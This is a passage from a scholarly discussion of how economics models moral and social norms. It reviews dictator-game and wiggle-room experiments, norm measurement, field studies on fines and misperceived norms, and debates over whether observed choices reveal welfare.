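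Swindal asks how an individual decides what to do when more than one norm applies, and objects that Heath does not adequately explain where norms come from or what individuals contribute to changing them. The surgeon who knows about a colleague's error, for example, may accept principles of both loyalty and honesty towards patients. Under the model, she will follow whichever has more weight for her, but she probably wants to know how to weigh them, which the model does not explain.

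### Compliance and obligation

Each of these models requires the observer to know something that the choices he is explaining do not reveal by themselves.

| Model | What the observer must know besides those choices | How it represents someone who breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Bossert and Suzumura | Which options the norm forbids on each menu | It does not |
| Bicchieri | The rule, everyone's material payoffs, and what people believe others do and expect | She is not sensitive enough to the norm, or she doubts that others will comply |
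| Heath | Which principles the person accepts | Her desires outweigh the principle, or she loses control of herself |

An observer can estimate Carla's sensitivity or the weight of the painter's principle from some of their choices and use those estimates to predict others. But the observer cannot infer the rule itself from their choices without assuming what he wants to show, because some rule can be found to fit any choices. *Modeling exogenous moral norms* (Tippit, 2014) reviews several economic models of rule-based morality and does not identify any as the most accurate or robust.

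Models that represent the norm separately can capture some features of obligation that a single ranking cannot. Suppose Dev's k is zero. Bicchieri's formula predicts that he will keep his money, but N still requires him to pay if Carla does. The model can therefore distinguish what the rule requires of Dev from how disposed he is to comply. It can also identify Carla as the person who loses if he violates it.

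But N records a rule that people have adopted, possibly for no good reason. In the hospital where the staff expect one another to keep quiet about errors, that rule is silence, so the surgeon's report counts as a violation in the model. Bicchieri does not claim that norms are good just because people follow them, and she describes how a norm can survive even when most people privately dislike it, as when women wear a veil because each believes the others think she should.

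Bicchieri also distinguishes social norms from moral ones, which she thinks demand an unconditional commitment, at least in principle. If every other trustee in town were stealing and nobody expected any better, the conditions for following a social norm of honesty would not be met, but the trustee would still have a duty to the child. She might also still prefer to be honest, though her preference would not be the conditional kind that Bicchieri's account describes.

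Lahno's *Norms as Equilibria* (2016) surveys theories of this kind, including Bicchieri's and Herbert Gintis's, and concludes that fully understanding normativity, or the power of norms to motivate people, seems impossible in principle within a traditional, pure theory of rational choice. Bicchieri's account partly avoids this problem by including beliefs about what people ought to do. If Carla pays because she thinks Dev is entitled to expect it, the model can include her belief but does not explain what would make it true.

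Heath also claims that moral judgements are about the social norms that govern people's interactions. Mendola finds this implausible, and the hospital case supports the objection. A patient who says that the surgeon should have reported the error is not making a claim about the staff's norms. Heath thinks people can criticise their morality only from within, one part at a time, so he could answer that the patient is appealing to other norms, such as honesty. That may describe well how people argue about the hospital. But if the surgeon gives loyalty more weight than honesty, the model correctly predicts that she will stay silent, and the patient can still say that she weighed them wrongly.

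## Experiments on whether people follow norms or prefer outcomes

Modeling norms separately from preferences takes more work, because the researcher has to find out what the norm requires before predicting anything. That work would be wasted if a simpler assumption predicted people's choices just as well. The obvious simpler assumption is that each person has a stable ranking of who gets what, in which other people's gains matter. Experimental economists have tested this assumption many times, mostly with one very simple game.

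### Giving money to strangers

In a dictator game, an experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, some money and lets her share it with another participant, who has no say. Usually, neither learns who the other is. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) traces the game in economics to 1986, when Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students to imagine dividing $20 with someone else, either equally or by keeping $18 for themselves. Three-quarters chose the equal division. In later experiments with real money, usually more than 60 per cent of dictators gave something, and the average gift was about a fifth of the money.

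A dictator who cared only about her own payoff would give nothing. Economists responded with social-preference models, which give weight to other people's payoffs. In the best-known one, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, people dislike inequality. If x is a person's own payoff and y is the other person's, her utility is

U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0).

The number α measures how much she minds having less than the other person, and β how much she minds having more. Other models add a fraction of y to her utility, or make her utility depend on her share of the total. All these models rank results only by final payoffs, so they use what Sen calls culmination outcomes.

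### An option to take

List tested such models by adding options that a generous person should ignore. He recruited undergraduates at the University of Maryland and gave every dictator and recipient $5. Each dictator received another $5, which she could share in 50-cent steps.

She starts with $10 and the recipient with $5. Each dollar she gives costs her a dollar and narrows the gap between them by two, so her utility changes by 2β − 1 under Fehr and Schmidt's formula. She gives $2.50, which makes them equal, if β is above one half, and nothing if it is below. In practice many people give some other amount, and a model can allow for this by making large gaps matter disproportionately.

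The share of dictators who gave something fell sharply when they could also take a dollar from the recipient. If dictators were acting on preferences over outcomes, that share should have stayed the same. Taking would widen a gap that the dictator who gave $2.50 was willing to pay to close, so she should still give $2.50. Only people who gave nothing before should be tempted to take.

| Dictator's options | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to recipient |
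|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

In the last version, everyone first spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity. Dictators earned $10 for this work and recipients earned $5. The possible final payoffs were the same as when the money was a windfall. The median dictator with windfall money took $4.50, but 31 of the 47 dictators who had earned their money neither gave nor took. A ranking of final payoffs cannot explain this difference, because it leaves out where the money came from.

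List suggests that the set of options changes which norm people think applies. Keeping everything is the most selfish option for a dictator who can only give, but a middling one for a dictator who can also take. Similarly, the medium slice of cake becomes acceptable to Baccelli's guest once someone adds a large one.

Each dictator took part in only one version, so List did not observe anyone choosing inconsistently. People who gave in the first version could take money in the others without violating contraction consistency, though they could not switch to neither giving nor taking. But it is hard to see why someone would prefer giving a dollar to keeping everything, yet prefer taking a dollar to both. *Wigglers and the Willing*, a preprint on a related question, proposes having the same person make several kinds of allocation, which would help show whether individuals choose inconsistently.

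List also says that his experiment cannot identify the mechanism. A dictator who declines to take may feel that she has already shown some decency. She may also read the option to take as a hint that all the money is hers to divide.

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also let dictators take money. In the version closest to List's, they could give up to seven units or take up to two, and they too became less generous. Bardsley considers two interpretations. People's evaluations may depend on the set of options, as Sen would expect, or giving may be an artefact of the experiment. A student who receives money from a researcher and a form asking how much she wants to pass on may conclude that the researcher expects her to pass some on. Bardsley thinks the data favour the artefact, but he also concludes that economists should not exclude norms specific to a context. A student who tries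 to do what a researcher expects is arguably also following a norm about how to behave in experiments.

### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) varied what dictators knew about the payoffs. Each dictator chose between A and B. In the basic version, the payoffs were those of state 1 below. In another version, the payoffs were equally likely to be those of state 1 or state 2, and the dictator could click a button to find out which, at no cost.

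| Choice | State 1: dictator, recipient | State 2: dictator, recipient |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6, $1 | $6, $5 |
| B | $5, $5 | $5, $1 |

When dictators knew they were in state 1, 74 per cent chose B and gave up a dollar so that the recipient would get four more. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013) reports that 44 per cent of those who could click to learn the state did not, and 86 per cent of these chose A. Among those who clicked and found themselves in state 1, only 25 per cent chose A.

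A person with stable preferences over payoffs should not behave like this. Suppose a dollar for the recipient is worth w dollars to her.

1. In state 1, B costs her $1 and gives the recipient $4 more, so she prefers B if 4w is greater than 1, which means that w is greater than 1/4.
2. If she chooses A without clicking, she gets $6 and the recipient gets $3 on average, which is worth 6 + 3w to her.
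3. If she clicks and then chooses whichever option gives the recipient $5, she gets $5.50 on average, which makes the result worth 5.5 + 5w.
4. Clicking is therefore better for her if 2w is greater than 0.5, which again means that w is greater than 1/4.

Exactly the people who would choose B openly have a reason to click. About three-quarters should have clicked, but only 56 per cent did. The basic version had 19 dictators and the other had 32, so chance alone could explain the difference.

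Later work makes chance an unlikely explanation. In *Ignorance by choice* (2023), Vu, Soraperra and colleagues combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. They found that 40 per cent of people avoided easily available information about how their choice affected others, which made altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less common. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (2025), Grossman and Hua found that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45 per cent) in fourteen studies stayed ignorant, though rates in individual studies ranged from 16 to 73 per cent.

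Some participants who stay ignorant of the payoffs have probably just not paid attention, rather than looking for an excuse. Grossman and Hua report that ignorance fell sharply in one experiment when participants had to choose actively whether to see the payoffs, and fell further when they saw them unless they opted out. In another experiment, putting that decision on a separate screen from the choice between payoffs also reduced ignorance. But when ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice, participants readily look even if the default is not to, which suggests that many of the others stayed ignorant deliberately.

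Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Other experiments show that appearances to others matter. In 2006, Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let dictators quietly leave a $10 game with $9, and the recipient then got nothing and never learned of the game. About a third left, although they could have stayed and either kept all $10 or kept $9 and given the recipient $1. No sensible ranking of payoffs puts $9 for the dictator and nothing for the recipient above both of those outcomes. Almost nobody left when the recipient would not have learned of the game even if the dictator stayed.

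Spiekermann describes a larger experiment by Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner, in which 701 members of the German public decided how they would divide either €1,000 or €3,000. Half of €1,000 is €500, so someone with €3,000 could give €500 and appear to have shared equally. When the recipient would learn the real sum, 2.6 per cent gave exactly €500 of the €3,000, compared with 7.6 per cent when the recipient would not. Some people do try to deceive the recipient this way, but not many.

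Participants' concern for how others see them cannot fully explain why they avoid information. *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the original result under double-blind conditions, in which even the researchers could not connect a choice with the person who made it. Participants who still avoid information under these conditions may be protecting their opinion of themselves.

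They may also be following a norm. Spiekermann and Arne Weiss suggest that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know that the other person will otherwise lose out. That norm would allow a dictator who has not clicked to choose A without deceiving herself. The norm is convenient, and many people would say that she also had a duty to find out, but a person who sincerely accepts it is not pretending to be fair. In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) object that the original explanation does not separate excuses, feelings and norms. They distinguish fear of looking bad, a changed perception of the norm, and anticipated guilt, each of which could produce the same choices.

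### Measuring the norm before predicting the choice

A change of norm could explain List's results, but a researcher needs evidence of the norm other than the choices themselves, as with Bossert and Suzumura's list of forbidden choices. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) presents a way to measure the norm separately from people's choices.

Experimenters describe a game to people who are not playing it and ask them to rate how socially appropriate each possible act is, from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate". A rater earns extra money if her rating matches the one other raters give most often, so she is paid to report what she thinks is the shared view rather than her own. If she thinks keeping everything is fine but expects most people to disapprove, she does best to rate it as inappropriate.

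Krupka and Weber convert the ratings into numbers between −1 and 1 and average them, which gives N(a), the appropriateness of act a. A dictator's utility from the act is

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a),

where π(a) is the money that results, V is how much she values it, and γ is how much she cares about behaving appropriately.

One experiment compared two dictator games with the same possible final payoffs. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and decides how much to give the other person, who starts with nothing. In the "bully" version, each starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Raters thought it worse to take the other person's $5 than to keep the whole $10, though the dictator ends up with $10 and the other person with nothing in both cases. Dictators also chose an equal split more often in the bully version.

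To see how the model explains this, suppose a dictator values money at face value and considers only keeping $10 or dividing it equally. Suppose also that the ratings are −0.8 for keeping everything and 0.8 for dividing equally in the standard game, but −1 and 1 in the bully game. If γ is 2.8, her utilities are:

| Game | Ends up with $10 | Divides equally |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 − 2.24 = 7.76 | 5 + 2.24 = 7.24 |
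| Bully | 10 − 2.80 = 7.20 | 5 + 2.80 = 7.80 |

She keeps everything in the first game and leaves the equal division in place in the second, although her taste for money and her concern for norms are the same in both. Her choices fit a stable ranking of payoffs only if she is indifferent between the two divisions.

The ratings are independent evidence because they come from people who are not making the choices, and the researcher can collect them before anyone plays. The researcher still has to estimate γ from choices, but adjusting it for every game would leave the model unable to predict behavior in a new one. Krupka and Weber report that the weights on money and on appropriateness were fairly constant across several experiments, including some already published by other researchers, so they could use estimates from one experiment to predict the effect of a change in another. These predictions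 are the strongest part of their evidence. List's dictators were less generous when they had the option to take money, while Krupka and Weber's were more generous when they started from an equal division, and it would be difficult to guess both effects from payoffs alone.

Raters' own interests may affect what they report. In an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez that Spiekermann describes, proposers could offer an equal division of $10, a division of $8 to $2 in their own favour, or a coin toss between the two. The coin toss was considered fair by 81 per cent of proposers but only 51 per cent of recipients. By contrast, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) applied Krupka and Weber's method separately to dictators, recipients and uninvolved people, and found that the elicited norms were stable across the three groups. The two results may be compatible, since Bicchieri and Chavez's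 participants gave their own opinions, while Erkut and colleagues' participants had to match other people's.

A more basic limitation is that raters earn money by agreeing, and they could agree on something other than a norm. If everyone expects most dictators to give a third of the money, "very appropriate" may be the obvious rating for a third just because giving that amount is common. Even if N measures the shared standard perfectly, γ does not show why a dictator cares about it. She may accept the standard, fear disapproval or want to think well of herself. Sen listed these among the motives for leaving the comfortable chair, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

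### Rules that help nobody

Sharing money in a dictator game both follows a norm and benefits someone, so people may share out of concern for the other person. In *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016), Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov used a task in which following the rule benefits no one. Participants guide a figure across a computer screen past a series of red traffic lights. The instructions state that the rule is to wait for green, but nobody enforces it, and every second of waiting costs the participant money. The time a person waits measures how willing she is to follow a rule for its own sake.

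Kimbrough and Vostroknutov then had the same people play games with each other. Those who had waited longer at the light tended to give more in dictator games and to return more money to people who had trusted them. Groups of rule-followers were also better at sustaining contributions to a common fund. A general willingness to follow rules would explain both the waiting and the generosity. A preference for other people's gains does not readily explain the link, because waiting at the light benefits no one.

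Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) have since run a much larger series of experiments on the same question, testing 14,034 English-speaking participants online. *Why people follow rules* treats conformity as a function of intrinsic respect for rules, extrinsic incentives, social expectations and social preferences. In the baseline experiments, between 55 and 70 per cent of participants followed the rule even though they acted alone and anonymously, breaking it hurt nobody, and following it cost them money.

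A model that ranks payoffs among participants predicts that nobody will wait, because waiting only loses them money. Including the researchers' payoffs could explain waiting as a way to leave more money in their budget. But few participants are likely to have thought of it that way, and anyone who wanted to give money to a university could have found a less tedious way to do it.

The result does not show what kind of respect people have for rules. In the University of Amsterdam's summary, *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Lucas Molleman says people act "out of a sincere belief in the legitimacy of rules" and a wish to meet others' expectations. But the rule in these experiments was arbitrary, so its legitimacy could come only from the researchers who set it. Participants may have waited because they respect rules, because they had agreed to take part in a study, or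 because waiting at a red light is a habit. People may also think about what others would expect even when no one is watching.

The traffic-light experiment also does not show whether the rule outweighs the money or, as Raz's theory would suggest, excludes it from consideration. Hoeft and colleagues (2025) compare Raz's account of legal norms with the economic one. On the economic account, a legal norm is one more consideration to weigh, whereas on Raz's it can simplify a decision, at least when little is at stake. Both accounts predict that people will wait at the light when waiting loses them only small change. To tell the accounts apart, an experiment would have to vary the reasons against waiting, as in the soldier's case.

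### Late parents

*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports the best-known field experiment on norms. They recorded how often parents collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa over twenty weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Late arrivals about doubled in the centres with the fine, and did not fall back after these centres dropped it in the seventeenth week.

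If parents only weighed the convenience of being late against its cost, a fine should have reduced lateness. The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged not to keep the teachers waiting, and that the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. On this account, the fine changed lateness from breaching a duty to paying for a service, a difference in the kind of act, much as the skipper's £200 could be a fine or a bribe.

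Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that involves no such change. Parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and the centre might have refused to keep their child. When it announced a small fine, they learned that this was probably the worst they had to fear. The fine would then have given them information about the centre, as the offer of cocaine in Sen's example gave the woman information about her host. This explanation also fits the last weeks of the experiment, because parents would still have known this after the fine ended. An explanation based on norms fits those weeks only if we also assume that a lost obligation is slow to return.

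The experiment recorded when parents arrived but not what they thought about being late, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Several hundred families took part, but parents at the same centre see and imitate each other, so for many purposes the sample is closer to ten centres than to hundreds of independent people. In 2010, Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues reported a similar pattern in Norway, where patients waiting for a place in long-term care stayed in hospital longer if the hospital fined municipalities for the delay. This was not a replication, and hospitals with worse delays may have been more likely to impose fines. Neither study supports a general claim that fines weaken obligations, but they do show that an economist cannot safely assume that fines don't.

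### Norms, self-image or richer preferences

The experimental economists Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson think such results call for a different starting point. In *Humanomics* (2019), they draw on Adam Smith's *Theory of Moral Sentiments* to argue that people follow rules of conduct, which they learn by seeing what others approve of and resent. Payoffs still matter because they show whether an act helps or harms someone, but people respond to the conduct, especially to what the other person evidently intended.

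In an experiment that Vernon Smith published with Kevin McCabe and Mary Rigdon in 2003, one player could end the game with $20 for each or pass the decision to a second player, who chose between $25 each and a division that gave her $30 and the first player $15. When the first player had chosen to pass, 65 per cent of second players chose the equal division. When the rules made the first player pass, only 33 per cent did, although the second player's two options were the same. Smith and Wilson would say that she owed gratitude only to someone who had deliberately taken a risk for her benefit.

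A ranking of payoffs cannot explain the difference, but a preference that also depends on beliefs about other people's intentions can. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model of reciprocity, a person cares more or less about someone else depending on how kind she believes that person's intentions are. This model is consistent with the result and doesn't assume that people follow rules of conduct. Reciprocity and rule-following are easier to tell apart at the traffic light, where there is nobody to be kind or unkind.

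Dana, Weber and Kuang's self-image explanation fits the dictator experiments well. It also explains why people avoid information, which we would not expect from gratitude or simple obedience to rules. But it still needs a norm, because people can protect their image of themselves as fair only if there is a standard of fairness they might fail to meet. It differs from Smith and Wilson's explanation in why people comply, and therefore in what they do when they can break the spirit of a norm without noticing.

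In an experiment by James Konow, which Spiekermann also describes, everyone stuffed ten envelopes, but the "dictators", who divided the joint earnings, earned more per envelope for arbitrary reasons. They kept 59 per cent on average. They then divided money between two strangers in the same positions, and still favoured the one with the higher rate, though they had nothing to gain. People who had not first divided money for themselves gave the two strangers equal amounts. Some of the dictators had apparently adopted a standard that suited them and then applied it sincerely, so it would be misleading to ask whether they were following a norm or their interests.

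In *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2024), Valerio Capraro, Joseph Halpern and Matjaž Perc review evidence that people choose differently when the wording changes but the payoffs do not. In dictator games, for example, choices depend on whether the instructions call an option "stealing" or use a more neutral or favourable word. Capraro and colleagues keep the idea of preference but propose that utility functions should take descriptions as inputs, so that a person can value "stealing $5" and "taking $5" differently.

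The reply to Sen about the last apple allowed two descriptions only when something about the basket had changed, but here the description alone can matter. Some of the resulting differences in choice look like mistakes, as with the patient whose answer depended on how someone described the operation. Others seem reasonable, because a participant who hears the experimenter call an act stealing has learned something about how other people regard it, and possibly about whose money it is. Comparing choices under the two descriptions does not show whether a participant made a mistake or responded reasonably to new information.

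Claims about how much a person values a description need independent evidence, just as claims about norms do. A researcher could measure what the words convey by first asking people how appropriate an act sounds under each description, as Krupka and Weber do. The two models would then make the same predictions wherever wording changed choices only by changing how appropriate the act seemed. To tell the models apart, an experimenter would need to find two descriptions under which raters judge the act equally appropriate, then test whether dictators still choose differently under them.

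## What observed choices leave out about welfare and wrongdoing

Dictator games and traffic lights help economists work out which model best predicts what people will do. Economists also use rankings inferred from choices to advise on questions such as whether a new law would make people better off, but a ranking that predicts someone's choices perfectly can still be a poor basis for advice.

### Working to death

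Sen gives the example of workers who die from overwork. An observer could say that they prefer work to rest, or that they prefer rest but feel bound by duty to keep working.

Suppose Mari can leave her office at six, eight or eleven in the evening, though on some days only two of these times are possible. She always leaves at the latest possible time. In a taste model, she likes eleven best, then eight, then six, and follows no norm. In a duty model, her preferences are reversed, but her colleagues expect everyone to stay as long as they can, and she accepts this. In the notation of permissibility functions, K(S) then contains only the latest time on the menu S, so her tastes never affect her choice.

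The two models predict the same choice from every menu, so an observer cannot learn which is right by recording when Mari leaves. If the government were considering a law to close all offices at six, both models would predict that Mari will go home at six, but only one would predict that she will like it.

| | Without the law, she leaves at eleven | With the law, she leaves at six |
|---|---|---|
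| Taste model | Her favourite time | Her least favourite time |
| Duty model | Her least favourite time | Her favourite time |

An adviser who wants Mari to have the evenings she would like should oppose the law if the taste model is right and support it if the duty model is right.

The adviser could look for other choices that separate the models. If Mari would move to a similar firm that closes at six, she probably wants to rest, just as the newspaper reader's choice of newsstand showed what she wanted. But Mari may feel that leaving would let her colleagues down, and then duty would also determine which firm she works for. The adviser could ask whether she would go home at six if nobody minded. A yes would support the duty model, though she might say no if she is ashamed of wanting to rest.

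Even the right model would not show him whether the long evenings are good for Mari. She may love her work and not know that it is harming her heart.

### When preferences are evidence of welfare

Preferences in Hausman's sense can reflect duties, so satisfying them need not make a person better off. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, propose that preferences are only evidence of welfare, and only when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Economists can then use preferences to assess policies without a philosophical theory of welfare, much as a doctor can use a thermometer without a theory of heat.

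Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, divides Hausman's view into three conditions. People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent judges of what is good for them, and aim at their own well-being when they choose. Hersch imagines someone who knowingly drinks water containing arsenic because only her death will convince the authorities that the water supply of millions of people is poisoned. She satisfies the first two conditions, but nobody should infer from her choice that the drink was good for her.

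Mari fails the condition about beliefs if she doesn't know the risk to her health, and on the duty model she fails the condition about aims. An adviser who has only seen when she leaves cannot tell whether she meets either condition. He has to know something about her beliefs and motives before he can treat her choices as evidence of her welfare. An economist who excludes beliefs and motives from economics therefore cannot use Hausman's account to justify welfare economics.

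Hausman suggests that economists use platitudes to decide when the conditions hold. Most people agree that enjoyment usually makes a life better and illness usually makes it worse, whichever theory of welfare they accept. These platitudes are enough to raise doubts about Mari's evenings. Hersch replies that platitudes also support other measures, such as surveys of life satisfaction. Suppose people pay more for large houses far from work, but those who buy them report being less satisfied than people in small flats close to work. If platitudes support both measures, a city cannot use Hausman's account to decide which kind of home to encourage.

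An adviser could use both choices and satisfaction surveys and look for the reason they disagree. Perhaps buyers underestimate how tiring the journey will be, so their choices fail the condition about judgement. But buyers may instead care about something the surveys miss, and then the adviser can hardly avoid taking a view on what welfare is. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also thinks Hausman and McPherson's strategy needs more work before it supports relying on preferences.

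Other philosophers connect preference and welfare more closely. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* discusses theories on which a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her informed preferences. Such theories deal well with Mari's ignorance, because an adviser can ask what she would prefer if she knew the risk, but less well with her sense of duty. If she knew the risk and still stayed, they would seem to imply that staying was good for her, unless they also excluded preferences that do not concern her own life. To exclude those preferences, the adviser again needs to know why she stays.

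In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), Hausman argues that when preferences are not good evidence of what benefits people, there is little reason to satisfy them. This may go too far. A woman who wants a plain funeral will not benefit from getting one, but her family has some reason to respect her wishes anyway.

### Husbands who misjudge one another

Mari might also be wrong about her colleagues. Each of them might want to go home at six and stay only because the others seem to want everyone to stay. They would then all be following a norm that none of them supports. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, where most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others disagree with it.

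Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly make the final decision on whether their wives take a job. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and held sessions of about thirty men from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the other men in his session. Each man stated anonymously whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home and guessed how many of the others agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. Eighty-seven per cent agreed, but about three-quarters guessed too low.

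The researchers then showed a random half of the men how others in their session had answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among men who had not seen the answers, 23 per cent chose the service. The figure was 9 percentage points higher among those who had. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support. In that group, 21 per cent of those who had not seen the answers chose the service, compared with about 33 per cent of those who had.

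The researchers telephoned the men three to five months later. Among wives of men who had seen the answers, about 16 per cent had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives, and about 6 per cent had been interviewed for one, compared with 1 per cent. The sample was too small to show whether more of them had found jobs. These figures rely on husbands' reports and leave out about a quarter of the original sample, although Bursztyn and colleagues found no sign that the missing men differed from the rest.

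Some men took the gift card because they thought their neighbours would disapprove of their wives working, so an observer who inferred that these men did not want their wives to work would be mistaken. But fear of disapproval does not explain every choice, since about two-thirds of the men still took the card after learning what their neighbours thought. A man may believe that women should be allowed to work but not want his own wife to, or he may doubt that the service is any good.

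A defender of preference models can count the neighbours' expected disapproval as part of the option if he knows what the husbands believe about one another. But his model still leaves out the wives' wishes, which the experiment in Riyadh did not record. If a woman stays at home because her husband misjudges what his neighbours would think, her staying there reveals very little about what she wants.

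In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women either a one-day job making calls from home or similar work in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. The company did not need their husbands' written approval. Some of the women first learned that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Among the women who did not learn this, 18 per cent chose the malls, and the share was 15 percentage points higher among those who did. Women, too, apparently based their choices partly on what they thought men would accept.

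The men could have overstated their support to please the researchers. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some participants in the national survey a list of opinions and asked only how many they agreed with. By comparing answers for lists with and without the statement about women's work, they estimated support at 80 per cent without knowing any individual's answer. This was close to the 82 per cent who agreed openly. A later survey of students at King Saud University, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns in answers about how women's work affects the family. So the men's mistake about support for a right to work may not extend to every opinion about working mothers.

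The political economist Timur Kuran describes a related phenomenon, preference falsification, in which people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. If enough people do this, they mislead one another about what is acceptable. People can be misled even when nobody lies. In another survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, many Saudi men said they rarely discussed women's work with male friends and relatives, and these men misjudged other men's views much more than those who often discussed it.

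Kuran used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. To see how such a surprise can happen, suppose ten members of a hospital's staff privately want surgeons to report their errors. Two of them will say so once one other person has. The third will speak once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Nobody speaks, because everyone is waiting for somebody else. Then one of the two who needed only one other person gets a job elsewhere and no longer minds going first. After she speaks, the other one does too, followed by the third, and so on until all ten have spoken.

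An observer who inferred opinions from conduct would think that the whole staff had changed its mind about reporting errors, when nobody had. He could correctly say that each of them had preferred silence, all things considered, as long as the others were silent. But he would be wrong about all ten if he told the hospital that its staff were content with the old rule.

### Consumers and citizens

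People can also want different things as private individuals and as members of a public. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff describes asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few wanted to visit the valley as it was, and many more would have enjoyed the resort. But when he asked whether the government was right to allow it, nearly all said no.

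In Sagoff's view, the students spoke as consumers when they said where they would like to spend a weekend, and as citizens when they said what the country should do with the valley. *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* describes consumers as pursuing private interests and expressing preferences, and citizens as debating the public interest and appealing to values. No method of calculation determines how such a debate should end.

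Sagoff criticises the practice of valuing nature by what people would pay to protect it. The view of a wild valley has no market price, so economists often use contingent valuation, a survey that asks people how much they would pay. Suppose a dam would flood a valley and bring local farmers a net benefit of £30,000. Of 1,000 households, 400 say they would each pay £50 to stop it, and the others would pay nothing. The total is £20,000, so a simple cost-benefit analysis favours the dam.

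Suppose £12,000 of this comes from households who will never see the valley and simply think it wrong to flood it. The analysis treats the flooding as a £12,000 loss to them. Sagoff would say they have given an opinion about what the community ought to do, not reported a loss, and that others should answer it with reasons. If opinions count in proportion to what people would pay for them, a rich household's view of right and wrong also counts for more than a poor one's, which we would condemn in a court.

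Leaving out the £12,000 makes the valley seem worth only £8,000, and the people who care most about it on principle no longer affect the result. This would be harmless if a council considered their arguments separately, but not if it decided by the calculation alone. *The Indifference Curve* also warns that removing the moral part of people's answers leaves the practitioner in a riskier position. It notes that by 1998 Sagoff himself accepted that such surveys might have a role when a community is forming common norms.

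Kopp, in *Environmental Economics Not Dead but Thriving*, defends economists by pointing out that their surveys can measure the value people place on the mere existence of an unspoiled place, which brings ethical concerns into calculations that used to ignore them. American laws passed in 1980 and 1990 require those who spill oil or hazardous substances to pay for restoring nature and for the services lost, and a court that counted only lost fishing trips and left out existence value would usually order them to pay less.

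Kopp also argues that preferences include personal codes of conduct, and that people who act on these codes are better off for doing so. He cites Richard Dudgeon, a Bernard Shaw character whom Sen had discussed in connection with commitment. Dudgeon is willing to hang in another man's place, and denies that he does it from love or sympathy. Kopp grants that this is heroic but says Dudgeon acted "for his own personal benefit".

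The claim that Dudgeon benefited is hard to accept unless "benefit" just means getting what one chooses, and Sen regards that kind of egoism by definition as an evasion. *The Indifference Curve* notes that examples of real altruism cannot refute it, but a definition also provides no evidence that Dudgeon was better off. A man who could not live with himself after letting someone else hang may have something to gain, but Kopp would have to show that this gain was larger than the loss of his life.

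Kopp has a better argument from his own donations to charity. He gives because he thinks he should, but gives less when money is short because he also has duties to his children. People do trade their principles against other things, as the painter does when someone offers her £600. But this doesn't show that they benefit from following their principles, since a person can weigh two duties and expect to gain from neither.

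In *Four Dogmas of Environmental Economics* (1994), Sagoff rejects the assumptions that choices reveal preferences and that people always choose what they expect to benefit them. He also argues that the economists' theory leads to absurdity. Suppose a factory's smoke spoils a neighbourhood, and the residents would together pay more for clean air than the factory would need to stop. If they don't strike a bargain, the effort of organising one must have seemed too great. A theorist who counts this effort as a cost like any other has to conclude that the residents prefer the smoke, given what it would take to get rid of it. The theorist would have to say the same about any situation that people have failed to change, and so could never use the theory to recommend a change.

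Many economists would answer that a government can sometimes act more cheaply than a thousand residents can, so the smoke may be inefficient. Sagoff thinks the case for regulation should rest on other grounds. Whoever is right about efficiency, the residents' failure to organise is poor evidence that they are content. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Sagoff's later book, *Price, Principle and the Environment*, his central objection is that economists treat a person's reasons for protecting nature as benefits to that person.

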